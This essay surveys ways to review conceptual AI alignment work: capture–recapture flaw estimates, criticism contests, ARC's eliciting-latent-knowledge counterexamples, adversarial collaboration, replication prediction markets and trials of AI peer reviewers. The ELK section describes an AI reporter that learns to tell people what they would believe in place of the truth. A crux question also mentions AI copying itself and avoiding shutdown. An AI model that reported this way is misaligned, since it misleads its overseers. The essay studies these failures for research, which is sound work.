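A list of errors doesn't show how many are left. Poldrack had checked a tenth of the studies that Jan Wessel, the paper's author, had surveyed. Wessel then had trainees recheck all the studies, and they found more mistakes but also made some new ones. He calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error and never caught it.

Software engineers have used a method called capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and later make a second catch. If half the marked fish turn up in the second catch, that catch probably contains about half of all the fish.

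Suppose that one critic finds 8 flaws in a paper and another, working separately, finds 6. Four flaws are on both lists. The second critic found 4 of the first critic's 8, or half. If the second critic finds half of all flaws, and found 6, the paper must contain about 12:

$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{8\times6}{4}=12.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of flaws each critic found, and $m$ is the number they both found. Together they found $8+6-4=10$ different flaws, so about 2 remain unfound.

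The estimate assumes that the second critic is as likely to notice a flaw the first critic missed as one the first critic found. Critics who share a blind spot break that assumption. If the paper has 20 flaws, and 8 of them follow from an assumption about training that both critics learned from the same forum and never question, the critics can only find flaws among the other 12. Their lists would look the same as before and the estimate would still be 12, but 10 flaws would remain unfound instead of 2.

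The estimate can be badly wrong even if no flaw is invisible to both critics. Suppose that 6 of the 20 flaws are obvious, so each critic has an 80% chance of noticing each one, and 14 are subtle, with a 20% chance. Each critic finds 7.6 flaws on average, and 4.4 of them are on both lists. The formula then gives about

$$\frac{7.6\times7.6}{4.4}\approx13.$$

The two critics would have found about 11 flaws and would expect 2 more to remain, when the actual number is about 9. Both lists contain mostly obvious flaws, so they overlap a lot, which makes the search look more thorough than it was.

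Studies of real software inspections found the same bias. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that inspections don't fully meet the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the remaining faults. They got better estimates by adding a correction based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* proposes a version that allows for inspectors who tend to find the same faults. To use it, an editor would need to know how strongly the critics' findings are related, and two lists from one paper aren't enough to estimate that.

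Very different critics cause the opposite problem, an estimate that may be too high. A logician and a machine-learning researcher might find only one flaw in common, which would raise the estimate to 48. The paper may really have about that many flaws, or the two critics may have looked at different parts of it.

With prose arguments, it's often unclear whether two objections are the same. One critic might write that a premise is unsupported, and another that it conflicts with how networks train. If an editor counts these as two flaws instead of one, the overlap in the original example falls from 4 to 3, the estimated total rises from 12 to 16, and the estimated number still to be found rises from 2 to 5. An editor could reasonably use the method as a warning that if two critics working separately find few of the same flaws, a third is probably worth paying for. But a large overlap between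 critics with the same background is not a good reason to stop looking.

### The 2022 criticism contest

In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest for criticism of their own movement. People could enter by tagging a post on the EA Forum, or nominate someone else's work. In *Announcing a contest*, the organisers promised $100,000 in prizes, including $20,000 for each top-tier winner. They eventually gave $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries. That is about $350 per entry, a little less than ODYSSEY offered for one excellent review, and cheap if many of the entries were useful.

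A contest reaches critics whom an editor would never have thought of. But nobody has to answer the winners, so unlike the Red Team Challenge, it leaves no record of which objections were upheld or what authors changed. The judges also strongly influence which criticisms people write. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* praises the organisers for paying for public criticism, then draws attention to what the announcement says it will and won't reward. A later critic argued that most of the winning essays weren't the kind of criticism an outside sceptic would make. If that is right, the contest mainly paid for improvements within the movement's assumptions. Those can be valuable, but conceptual alignment also needs critics of the assumptions themselves.

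### Proposal and counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, develops ideas through repeated criticism. One side proposes a solution, the other describes a case in which it would fail, and the first side tries again. ARC used this method on what it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train an AI to answer simple questions honestly when it knows the answer.

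ARC's main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what will happen there, but people see only the video from a camera. If a thief stole the diamond and stuck a photograph of it in front of the lens, the video would look fine, even though the AI's internal calculations could represent the theft.

1. **Proposal.** Add a "reporter", a part of the system that reads those internal calculations and answers the question "Is the diamond still there?" Train it on cases where people are sure of the answer, and penalise every mistake.
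2. **Counterexample.** The reporter might learn to work out what a person watching the video would believe, and say that. In every training case the person is right, so this reporter scores as well as an honest one. When the thief uses the photograph, it answers yes.
3. **Revised proposal.** Add harder training cases, in which experts with better instruments can discover the truth.
4. **New counterexample.** The reporter might learn to predict what *those experts* would believe. It would then fail whenever a trick is good enough to fool them too.

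*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, written for general readers, explains that if the example answers contain no mistakes, training gives the AI no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling people what they think is true.

Nobody can yet test a training method on an AI far more capable than its trainers, but a critic can already refute the claim that the method works in *every* case by describing one coherent case where it fails, even an unlikely one. In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that it could describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of, and that these situations "may or may not come up in practice". A proposal that fails ARC's test might therefore still work on real systems, while passing shows only that the proposal survived the cases its critics could imagine.

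In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) paid outsiders for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Its staff both looked for counterexamples to the proposals and judged the results. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. An earlier announcement, *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, says that ARC would have given another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky if he had not been on its board.

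Some entries contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC. Most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it was surprised at how similar they were. When it published the results, it grouped the proposals by the counterexamples that applied to them. This saves a lot of reviewing, because one good counterexample can rule out dozens of proposals at once. But the similarity is poor evidence that people had run out of ideas, because the entrants all worked from the same technical report and may have shared its blind spots.

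An author can also disagree that an old counterexample applies. One LessWrong user sent ARC two rough proposals, which ARC thought its existing counterexamples covered. The user then posted both under *Prizes for ELK proposals* so that ARC could explain why. A public explanation like this is the author's main protection when the critic is also the judge.

### When opponents look for a test together

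The reviews of Joe Carlsmith's report showed which premises people disagreed about, but the reviewers never had to work together. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a large tournament in which AI specialists and generalist forecasters gave very different estimates of AI risk. In April and May 2023, the institute had people from both sides work together to find out why.

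There were 22 participants. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They discussed each other's arguments and then searched for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind. They wanted cruxes that could be answered by 2030.

The institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the concerned group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the 20-percentage-point gap by only about one point.

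It may seem odd that anyone can expect a gap to close, since people who expect to change their minds should do so now. The reason is that each side expects the *other* to be surprised. Suppose that a concerned person puts the risk at 20%. They think the evaluator's finding is 80% likely, and would move to 22% if it came and 12% if it didn't. On average they expect to stay where they are:

$$0.8\times22+0.2\times12=20.$$

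A sceptic who thinks the finding is only 10% likely expects the concerned person to end up at

$$0.1\times22+0.9\times12=13.$$

For a question to be a good crux, the two sides must disagree about what will happen, and the result must change somebody's mind. None of the questions the participants found met these conditions well enough to explain more than a small part of the gap between the two sides.

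The researchers found some evidence against the simplest explanation for the disagreement, that the participants hadn't understood each other or hadn't tried. There was more sign that they differed in general outlook, in ways that had little to do with AI in particular. The two groups were also much closer when asked how likely AI was to have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. Part of the original disagreement may therefore be about how soon AI would cause harm. But the new question counted major falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, so the longer period can't be the only reason the answers were closer.

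When the researchers turned the report into a journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the subtitle changed from exploring the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration to its "limits". The new subtitle seems fair if the aim is agreement. But a joint statement of what would change each side's mind is more useful to an editor. An author and a hostile referee could write one in an afternoon, and the journal could print it with the paper. If they can't find any observation that would change either one's mind, readers should know that too.

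### Too many objections, too early

One complaint about red teams is that people paid to find faults will always find some. Lubiana thought the code in the 2020 trial was better than most code in biology, but wrote, "I was being paid to review it, so I had to find something". The five critics filed 107 reports in total. The median was 11 each, so two of the critics filed at least 74 between them. Most reports were either repeats or not critical. If the authors spent a quarter of an hour answering each of the 107, they would have spent almost 27 hours in all.

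The pressure seems to have come from being hired as a critic, and the payments probably weren't the main cause. The critics got the same fee however many reports they filed, and told the organisers that the donations hadn't been a strong motive. A bounty for every objection would add to the pressure, and AI critics can produce objections at almost no cost.

This is a bigger problem for conceptual papers, because anyone can doubt a premise about future AI in one sentence, while a proper answer may take three pages. An editor could ask each critic for only their three strongest objections, and ask which part of the conclusion would be wrong if each objection were right. That would also give the arbiter a narrower question to rule on.

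The other complaint is that red teams lead researchers to abandon ideas that need more time. MIRI's *Inductive Coherence* is a plausible example. A red team in 2016 could have listed its faults accurately and had no reason to see it as a step towards logical induction.

ARC's contest shows that reviewers can criticize unfinished work harshly without penalizing it. ARC spent $250,000 on the main prizes for proposals about a problem it still considered unsolved, so entrants could earn money for an idea that later failed. ARC's worst-case standard may still discourage people from developing a method that would work in most real situations. None of these trials measured how many good ideas authors dropped after criticism, so we don't know how large this risk is.

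The timing and privacy of the review probably matter more than its tone. Lakens and Tiokhin think critics should ideally join a project at the start, because an experimenter who learns of a design flaw after collecting data has to collect it again. Someone writing a conceptual paper has no data to lose and can wait until the premises are clear enough to criticize. It also helps if the author hires the critics. Coles and his colleagues could accept that their study had serious problems and start another one without a rejection from a journal.

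## Prediction markets and bets on research claims

Someone who thinks a paper is wrong can also bet against it. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. This could suit a field with few reviewers, because traders can use what they know about a paper without writing a report, and a careless opinion costs them money. But someone eventually has to decide who won, which nobody can yet do for a speculative claim.

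### How a price becomes a probability

Suppose a contract costs 55 cents and pays $1 if an experiment's main result holds up when another team repeats it, and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the chance is 70% expects to gain 15 cents per contract, so they buy, pushing the price up. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% sells. The price settles at a rough average of traders' beliefs, weighted towards those who risk more money. *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015) calls this interpretation of the price reasonably robust, especially if traders start with equal sums and make fairly small bets.

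A market on a research paper may have only a few traders, so a buyer could wait days for a seller. Organisers can solve this with a program that always offers to trade and adjusts the price after each purchase. Under the usual rule, devised by the economist Robin Hanson, a trader who moves the price from $p_0$ to $p_1$ receives

$$b\ln\frac{p_1}{p_0}\ \text{if the event happens, and}\quad b\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\ \text{if it doesn't.}$$

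The organiser chooses $b$, which sets the size of the stakes. If $b$ is $100, moving the price from 50% to 70% earns about $34 if the event happens and loses $51 if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to gain about $8 from this move, and would expect less from moving the price anywhere else. So even a lone trader has a reason to set the price at the probability they believe. The organiser's loss on a market that opens at 50% can't exceed $b\ln 2$, or $69.

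All of this depends on resolution, the event or ruling that decides which side gets paid.

### Evidence from replication markets

Researchers have tested prediction markets most thoroughly on whether published experiments replicate. An experiment usually counts as replicated if a new team repeats it and gets a statistically significant result in the same direction.

Dreber and colleagues ran markets on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate and gave each participant $100 to trade with. The markets correctly predicted 29 (71%) of the 41 completed replications, counting a probability above 50% as a prediction of success. In a survey before trading, the participants' average answer was right for 23 of 40 studies. Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as experts lowered that to 20. Only 16 of the 41 studies replicated, so someone who always bet on failure would have been right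 25 times. The markets were right on four more, though nobody knew beforehand that most studies would fail.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled this project with three later ones, including the 2018 project in which Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right |
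|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 15 | 28 | 23 |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Many Labs 2, psychology | 24 | 11 | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 13 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 103 | 50 | 75 | 68 |

The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%, a gap that could easily be chance. The markets' forecasts were also closer to the outcomes (counted as 0 or 1), with an average error of 0.384 compared with 0.423 for the surveys. This second gap is too consistent to be chance, but much of it may come from averaging the survey answers, which pulls the result towards the middle. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of people who thought each study would replicate, the survey's error fell to 0.39. A journal could therefore get most of the benefit of a market from a short questionnaire.

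A newer comparison is somewhat more favorable to markets. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation with replication outcomes was 0.43 for market prices and 0.26 for survey answers. With only 28 studies, both figures are very uncertain. Traders were too optimistic, as in the earlier projects. They expected 70% of the studies to replicate, and 57% did.

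Low prices were more informative than high ones. In the pooled data, the markets predicted that 31 findings would fail to replicate, and 28 of them failed. Of the 72 findings the markets predicted would replicate, 25 failed. Peer reviewers also identify weak papers better than strong ones.

The traders may have got much of their accuracy from p-values, which conceptual papers lack. An experiment's p-value measures how likely chance alone would be to produce a result at least as strong. Gordon and colleagues report that findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and those with higher p-values 28%. Those rates imply that someone who bet that every finding in the first group would replicate and that all the others would fail would have been right about 75 times out of 103, at least as often as the markets.

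The largest test so far was part of SCORE, a research credibility programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and compares them with 37 replications. Markets and paid surveys together were right 73% of the time. Small groups that discussed each paper under a set procedure were right 68% of the time, a difference of about two papers. Forecasters may not need much experience. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims* (2025), beginners and more experienced participants did not differ significantly in accuracy.

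Even in replication markets, someone has to choose a resolution rule. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues, who ran SCORE's replications, compared 13 ways of deciding whether a replication had succeeded, and the share of successes ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Traders can cope with this if the organisers announce the rule in advance, but the price then estimates only the chance of success under that rule.

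### Betting on a near-term consequence

A contract on whether advanced AI will deceive its trainers might not pay out for decades. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a promise of $1 in 2070 is worth about 12 cents now, so even a trader who was certain of winning wouldn't pay more. A bet that AI will kill everyone has a further problem, because no winner would be alive to collect. Organisers therefore need contracts that settle on an earlier event, as a proxy for the original claim.

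They could choose a result that is more likely if the claim is true. A replication is itself a stand-in of this kind, and Dreber and colleagues warn that the chance of a successful replication isn't the chance that the hypothesis is true. They can convert one into the other because they know roughly how the experiments behave. Suppose that a replication succeeds 90% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false. If traders think the hypothesis has probability $h$, a price of 55% implies

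$$0.90h+0.05(1-h)=0.55,\qquad h\approx0.59.$$

Using each study's real figures, Dreber and colleagues estimated that the typical hypothesis had a 9% chance of being true before the original experiment and 56% after it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) objected to this step in a post also called *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, arguing that "the probability of being true" generally has no real meaning for such hypotheses. Conceptual arguments have the same problem, because an argument can be right about the danger but wrong about its cause, and a contract has to pay one side or the other.

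The conversion is much harder for alignment. For example, traders could bet on whether an experimenter will observe, by a given date, that an agent trained in a maze of red doors learns to seek red things. A reader can learn about deceptive alignment from the price only by knowing how likely that result is if the theory is true and if it is false. For a replication, both probabilities follow from the sample size and the statistical test. For a theory about far more capable systems, they are guesses, and people who disagree about the theory will probably disagree about them too. Participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk looked for good near-term questions and found none that could explain more than a small part of their disagreement.

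### Betting on a later panel

Organisers could instead promise that a panel of experts will judge the argument in, say, two years. Suppose that the panel calls sound arguments sound 70% of the time and calls unsound ones sound 40% of the time. A trader who thinks an argument has probability $h$ of being sound should value a contract on a "sound" verdict at

$$0.70h+0.40(1-h)=0.40+0.30h.$$

The contract is worth 61 cents at $h=0.70$ and 49 cents at $h=0.30$, so a disagreement of 40 percentage points about the argument changes the contract's value by only 12 cents. Someone certain that the argument is sound would pay only 70 cents, and someone certain that it is unsound would still pay 40.

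The price estimates the probability that the panel will approve the argument, not the probability that the argument is sound. A reader could try to infer from a price of 61% that the argument has a 70% chance of being sound, but that requires knowing the panel's error rates, which nobody can measure without knowing which arguments are sound. If the panel is more generous than the reader assumes, and approves 80% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, the same price implies only a 37% chance that the argument is sound. A trader can also make money by learning the panel's tastes and ignoring the argument.

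Losing such a bet needn't change anyone's mind much. If the panel rules "unsound", the trader who began at 70% should drop only to

$$\frac{0.70\times0.30}{0.70\times0.30+0.30\times0.60}\approx0.54.$$

After a "sound" verdict, the trader who began at 30% should rise only to 43%.

A 2016 bet worked in much this way. Gregory Lewis, who had criticised MIRI after Open Philanthropy's unflattering review, bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds, payable to a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman would win if Open Philanthropy's next review judged MIRI's research more favourably. Lewis conceded after the larger grant of 2017, and Shulman had him send the money to MIRI.

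The bet usefully made two critics of each other's views commit to a prediction that was resolved within about a year, and Lewis publicly admitted that he had lost. But it was about a funder's opinion, which depended heavily on one favourable outside reviewer, so Shulman could have won even if the research was useless for alignment. The terms were also loose. Open Philanthropy's own advisers remained sceptical on balance in 2017, so the loser could have disputed whether the new assessment was more favourable. Finally, a single bet at even odds shows only that Shulman put the chance above 50% and Lewis put it below, whereas a market could have shown how far above or below.

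The panel can be as small as one person. The 2022 tournament that led to the adversarial collaboration asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Relying on his judgment avoids arguments about a definition, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's standards as well as the progress of AI.

Panels also take up scarce reviewers' time. Dreber and colleagues suggest running markets on many studies and then replicating a random few. A journal could do the same with arguments. If it opened markets on 50 papers and had a panel judge five of them, chosen at random after trading closed, traders would have a reason to think about all 50. The journal would refund bets on the other 45. The panel would do a tenth of the work, and the journal would still get a forecast of the panel's opinion of every paper. Those forecasts would have all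 the limits of the panel's opinion.

### Betting on a later vote

LessWrong already has markets that resolve by community vote. When a post reaches 100 karma, a bot opens a market on whether it will finish in the top fifty of that year's review. The markets are on Manifold, a betting site that uses play money called mana. Every market opens at 14%, roughly the share of such posts that make the list. For 2024, there were 364 such posts for the 50 places.

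*The LessWrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents* reports that many of these markets had no human traders, and describes making easy profits by betting against unlikely posts, including obituaries and April Fools' jokes. At the opening price, a bet against a post costs 86 mana and returns 100 if the post misses the list. Markets that do attract traders have few of them. Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a listing of the bot's markets, shows several with five to nine traders each. Manifold's *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, a market on a survey of technical AI safety research, stood at 24% with apparently one trader.

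A price of exactly 14% therefore often means only that nobody has looked. Users never had much reason to look, since a correct bet was worth about ten cents even when they could still turn mana into dollars.

More traders would not remove the main problem, which is that a post's price can fall for reasons unrelated to its quality. The author bet against a list of 45 project ideas for interpretability researchers, despite thinking it was a good post and useful to the right readers, because voters seemed unlikely to choose it as among the best of the year. That was a sensible bet, but it would lower the price of a good post. Traders can also influence the result of a vote, since someone who has bet on a post can vote for it and write the review it needs to reach the final round. Few people will bother when the bets are in play money, but the temptation would grow with the stakes.

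### Scoring people against each other

Some methods need no later event. The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks each reviewer whether an argument is sound and what share of the other reviewers will call it sound. It then rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The score for an answer is

$$\ln\frac{\text{actual share who gave it}}{\text{predicted share}}.$$

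Suppose everyone predicts that 25% will say "sound", and 40% do. "Sound" scores $\ln(0.40/0.25)\approx0.47$ and "unsound" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)\approx-0.22$. Reviewers also earn points for predicting the split accurately. In theory, reviewers score best by answering honestly, because people treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think. Someone who finds the argument sound will therefore expect "sound" to be more common than the rest of the group predicts.

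Comparing reviewers' verdicts with their predictions of each other's verdicts can help a well-informed minority. If a few reviewers have found a subtle flaw, they know that most of their colleagues will miss it, while the colleagues don't suspect that anybody sees a problem. The verdict "unsound" is then more common than the reviewers predicted.

But a minority with a mistaken view can do equally well. In a survey on functional decision theory, for example, 30% of respondents might support it and correctly predict that 30% will, while the other 70% have barely heard of it and predict 5%. The average prediction is 12.5%, so support for the theory is surprisingly common, but only because the other 70% underestimated it. The method rewards sincere answers, including those based on a shared false premise. The theory behind the method also assumes a large group with similar background beliefs,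 whereas a conceptual paper may have three reviewers from different disciplines.

In a self-resolving market, people give forecasts one after another, and the market may close at random after any of them. The organisers pay most participants by how close their forecasts are to the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and so should know the most, but has no more access to the truth than the group had. If participants expect everyone else to give the conventional answer, the safest way to get paid is to give it too.

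### Accuracy now and opinions about later

If nobody can settle the long-term claims soon, a funder might listen to whoever has been most accurate about nearer events. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest that included the question about Bostrom, was partly meant to test whether this works. In it, 169 specialists and superforecasters predicted both short-term events and threats to humanity.

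*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, did little to change the views of either the superforecasters or the more worried specialists. People who were very worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This limits the use of near-term questions, because if both sides expect the same thing by 2025, no result in 2025 can show which is right. The worried participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was. The Bayesian truth serum would have lowered their scores for that error, although the error has no bearing on how dangerous AI is.

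By the time of the follow-up, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that specialists and superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy overall, and that participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

The specialists did better on AI progress alone, though both groups underestimated it. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, including the Olympiad, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and specialists gave 24.6%. This is a reason to trust the specialists more about the speed of AI progress. It is a much weaker reason to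 trust them about whether AI will escape human control, since someone can forecast progress well and still be wrong about control. The four results also aren't independent, because the same general improvement in AI models contributed to all of them.

Short-term accuracy may still help in judging long-term views, despite the missing correlation. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which pushes any real correlation towards zero. Many of the questions were also too easy to show much about skill, because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or trends that continued. Individual forecasters did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. More questions will resolve in 2030, including some on which the two sides differed more. On the Bostrom question, for example, specialists gave 9% and superforecasters gave 1%.

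### AI forecasters and thin markets

AI systems that search for evidence and estimate probabilities now forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result on another test. However, its superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment.

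Bots could trade in markets that are too small to interest people. Checking a LessWrong post for ten cents is a poor use of a researcher's time, but a program could check all 364. An organiser would still have to choose the bots carefully, since a team of all 274 bots in Wilson's comparison trailed the professionals by 12 points.

It is less clear that bots can judge research claims in a market with no other traders. Questions in these contests are usually about public events that will soon be settled. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cites who will win an election in Nepal and whether the United States will attack Iran. ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current market price on some questions. According to *The copier line*, 442 of its 527 forecasters scored worse than that price, and none demonstrably beat it. An AI system can therefore do well on those questions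 by staying close to the price human traders have set, but a new paper's market with no other traders has no price to copy.

SCORE provides direct evidence on research claims. It tried three automated methods for predicting whether findings would replicate, including a market in which all the traders were bots. None was consistently effective, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). SCORE began in 2019, however, and current AI forecasters may do much better.

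For conceptual papers, better forecasters would mainly be better at predicting whatever resolves the market, such as a panel's verdict. A bot that had read all of the panel's earlier reports could learn to predict its verdicts very well, including the mistaken ones.

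## AI reviewers and computer-checked proofs

AI systems can also write reviews. They are cheap and always available, which makes them appealing when reviewers are scarce. In recent trials, they were good at finding specific errors but much worse at judging how much those errors mattered.

### Two conference trials

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which took place in 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. At least two people also reviewed each paper.

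The system reviewed each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance. It could run code to test a calculation and search the web for earlier work, and it criticised and revised its own draft review. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

Authors and reviewers returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about a single review by a person or the AI. On a scale from −2 to 2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They scored worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38) and for making technical errors (by 0.22). Among reviewers and area chairs, 47% agreed that the AI had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI had changed their evaluation. The most common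 complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly.

People chose whether to answer, and a review can seem useful without being right. Biswas and colleagues therefore ran a second test. They had a language model plant errors in papers from the previous year's conference, one error per copy, and counted how many the reviews caught.

| Planted error in | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
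|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Experiments | 52% | 75% |
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All 783 errors | 43% | 64% |

The significance stage caught 53% of its errors, so the system detected some that it then left out of the final review. The test didn't count false alarms, and a language model judged whether each review had caught the error. Real errors may also be harder to find than planted ones.

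At ICLR 2025, AI advised the human reviewers instead. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*) randomly chose about half of 44,831 reviews, and an AI system privately sent suggestions to the reviewers before the papers' authors saw the reviews. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. By design, it added no new criticisms. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. The suggestions made no clear difference to which papers were accepted.

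Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews, whose writers had adopted most of the suggestions, with the originals and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Revised reviews were also about 80 words longer on average, and Goldberg and colleagues found in an experiment at NeurIPS that padding alone makes a review look better. The trial didn't test whether the criticisms were correct. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the suggestions. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but doubted that the tool added much substance. Help with clarity would still be useful to an author whose reviewer has written only that a premise is "unconvincing".

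### AI ratings and human ratings

*Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro on 45 economics and social science papers that human experts had already rated in The Unjournal's paid evaluations. The model received the same instructions as the experts. The rank correlation, which measures how similarly two raters order the papers, was 0.43 between two human experts and 0.44 between the model and one expert. The 0.44 is an adjusted figure, because the researchers had compared the model with the average rating of about two experts.

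By this measure, GPT-5 Pro was about as good as an extra expert. But with so few papers, the true figure for two humans could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.66. The model did worse on ordinary correlation, which reflects the distances between ratings as well as their order (0.34, against 0.57 for two humans). Its ratings were closer to the middle of the scale than people's, and on average 6.4 percentile points higher. It may also have seen discussion of some of the papers during training.

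A test with newer models found similar results. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 ICLR papers. ICLR had rejected a third of them, accepted a third as posters and chosen a third for talks. All three models rated accepted papers above rejected ones. The human reviewers also rated the talks above the posters, but none of the models did. The comparison favours the humans, because their ratings helped decide which papers got talks, and stronger models have appeared since. Still, this test gives no evidence that AI can pick out the best of several good papers.

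### Too lenient or too harsh?

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models' ratings of hypotheses, not papers, with 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists. The hypotheses were AI-generated and addressed puzzles from the scientists' own papers. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the models rated nearly everything a little above the middle of a nine-point scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores barely helped. No model's ratings correlated with the scientists' above 0.35 on any question.

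The models also rated AI-generated ideas higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them an average novelty score of 6.67, compared with 4.36 for the scientists' own hypotheses. An editor who uses AI to screen submissions may therefore favour authors who got their ideas from AI.

Jin (2026), in *What Makes a Good AI Review?*, found the opposite bias in some systems. Jin ran four published AI review systems on 48 AI safety and alignment papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, half of which had been accepted. One system, which consisted of a single prompt, seemed to recommend only 3% of the accepted papers with Claude Opus but 64% with GPT-4o. Most of the systems gave no explicit verdict, so Jin inferred one from each review's tone and counted unclear cases as rejections. Other ways of inferring the verdicts changed the figures, but the gap between the two models never fell below 46 percentage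 points. An AI reviewer's leniency depends heavily on the choice of model, so editors should test a reviewer on papers with known outcomes before trusting its recommendations.

Jin's results on individual criticisms are more useful. On rejected papers, Claude Opus with the same prompt found 44% of the concerns the official reviewers had raised, and 68% of those that had decided the outcome. But it treated 49% of its own concerns as decisive for accepted papers and 52% for rejected ones. In one case, the official reviewers noted that a measure "lacks formal validation of its estimator", a moderate problem that the authors resolved. The AI review turned this into a fatal objection that the measure didn't approximate what the paper claimed.

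Jin assumed that accepted papers have no decisive flaws, which is too generous to conference committees. But the committees' mistakes alone are unlikely to explain why the two percentages are so close. An editor can treat such a review as a list of things to check and ignore what it implies about how serious the problems are.

### Agreement as shared error

AI reviewers often agree with each other more than human reviewers do. In an appendix to *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), four models each ranked a set of conference papers and "accepted" the top quarter. Many pairs of models disagreed on fewer papers than the human committees at NeurIPS, which disagreed on about a quarter. Models from the same company agreed most, while some pairs from different companies agreed less than they would have by choosing at random.

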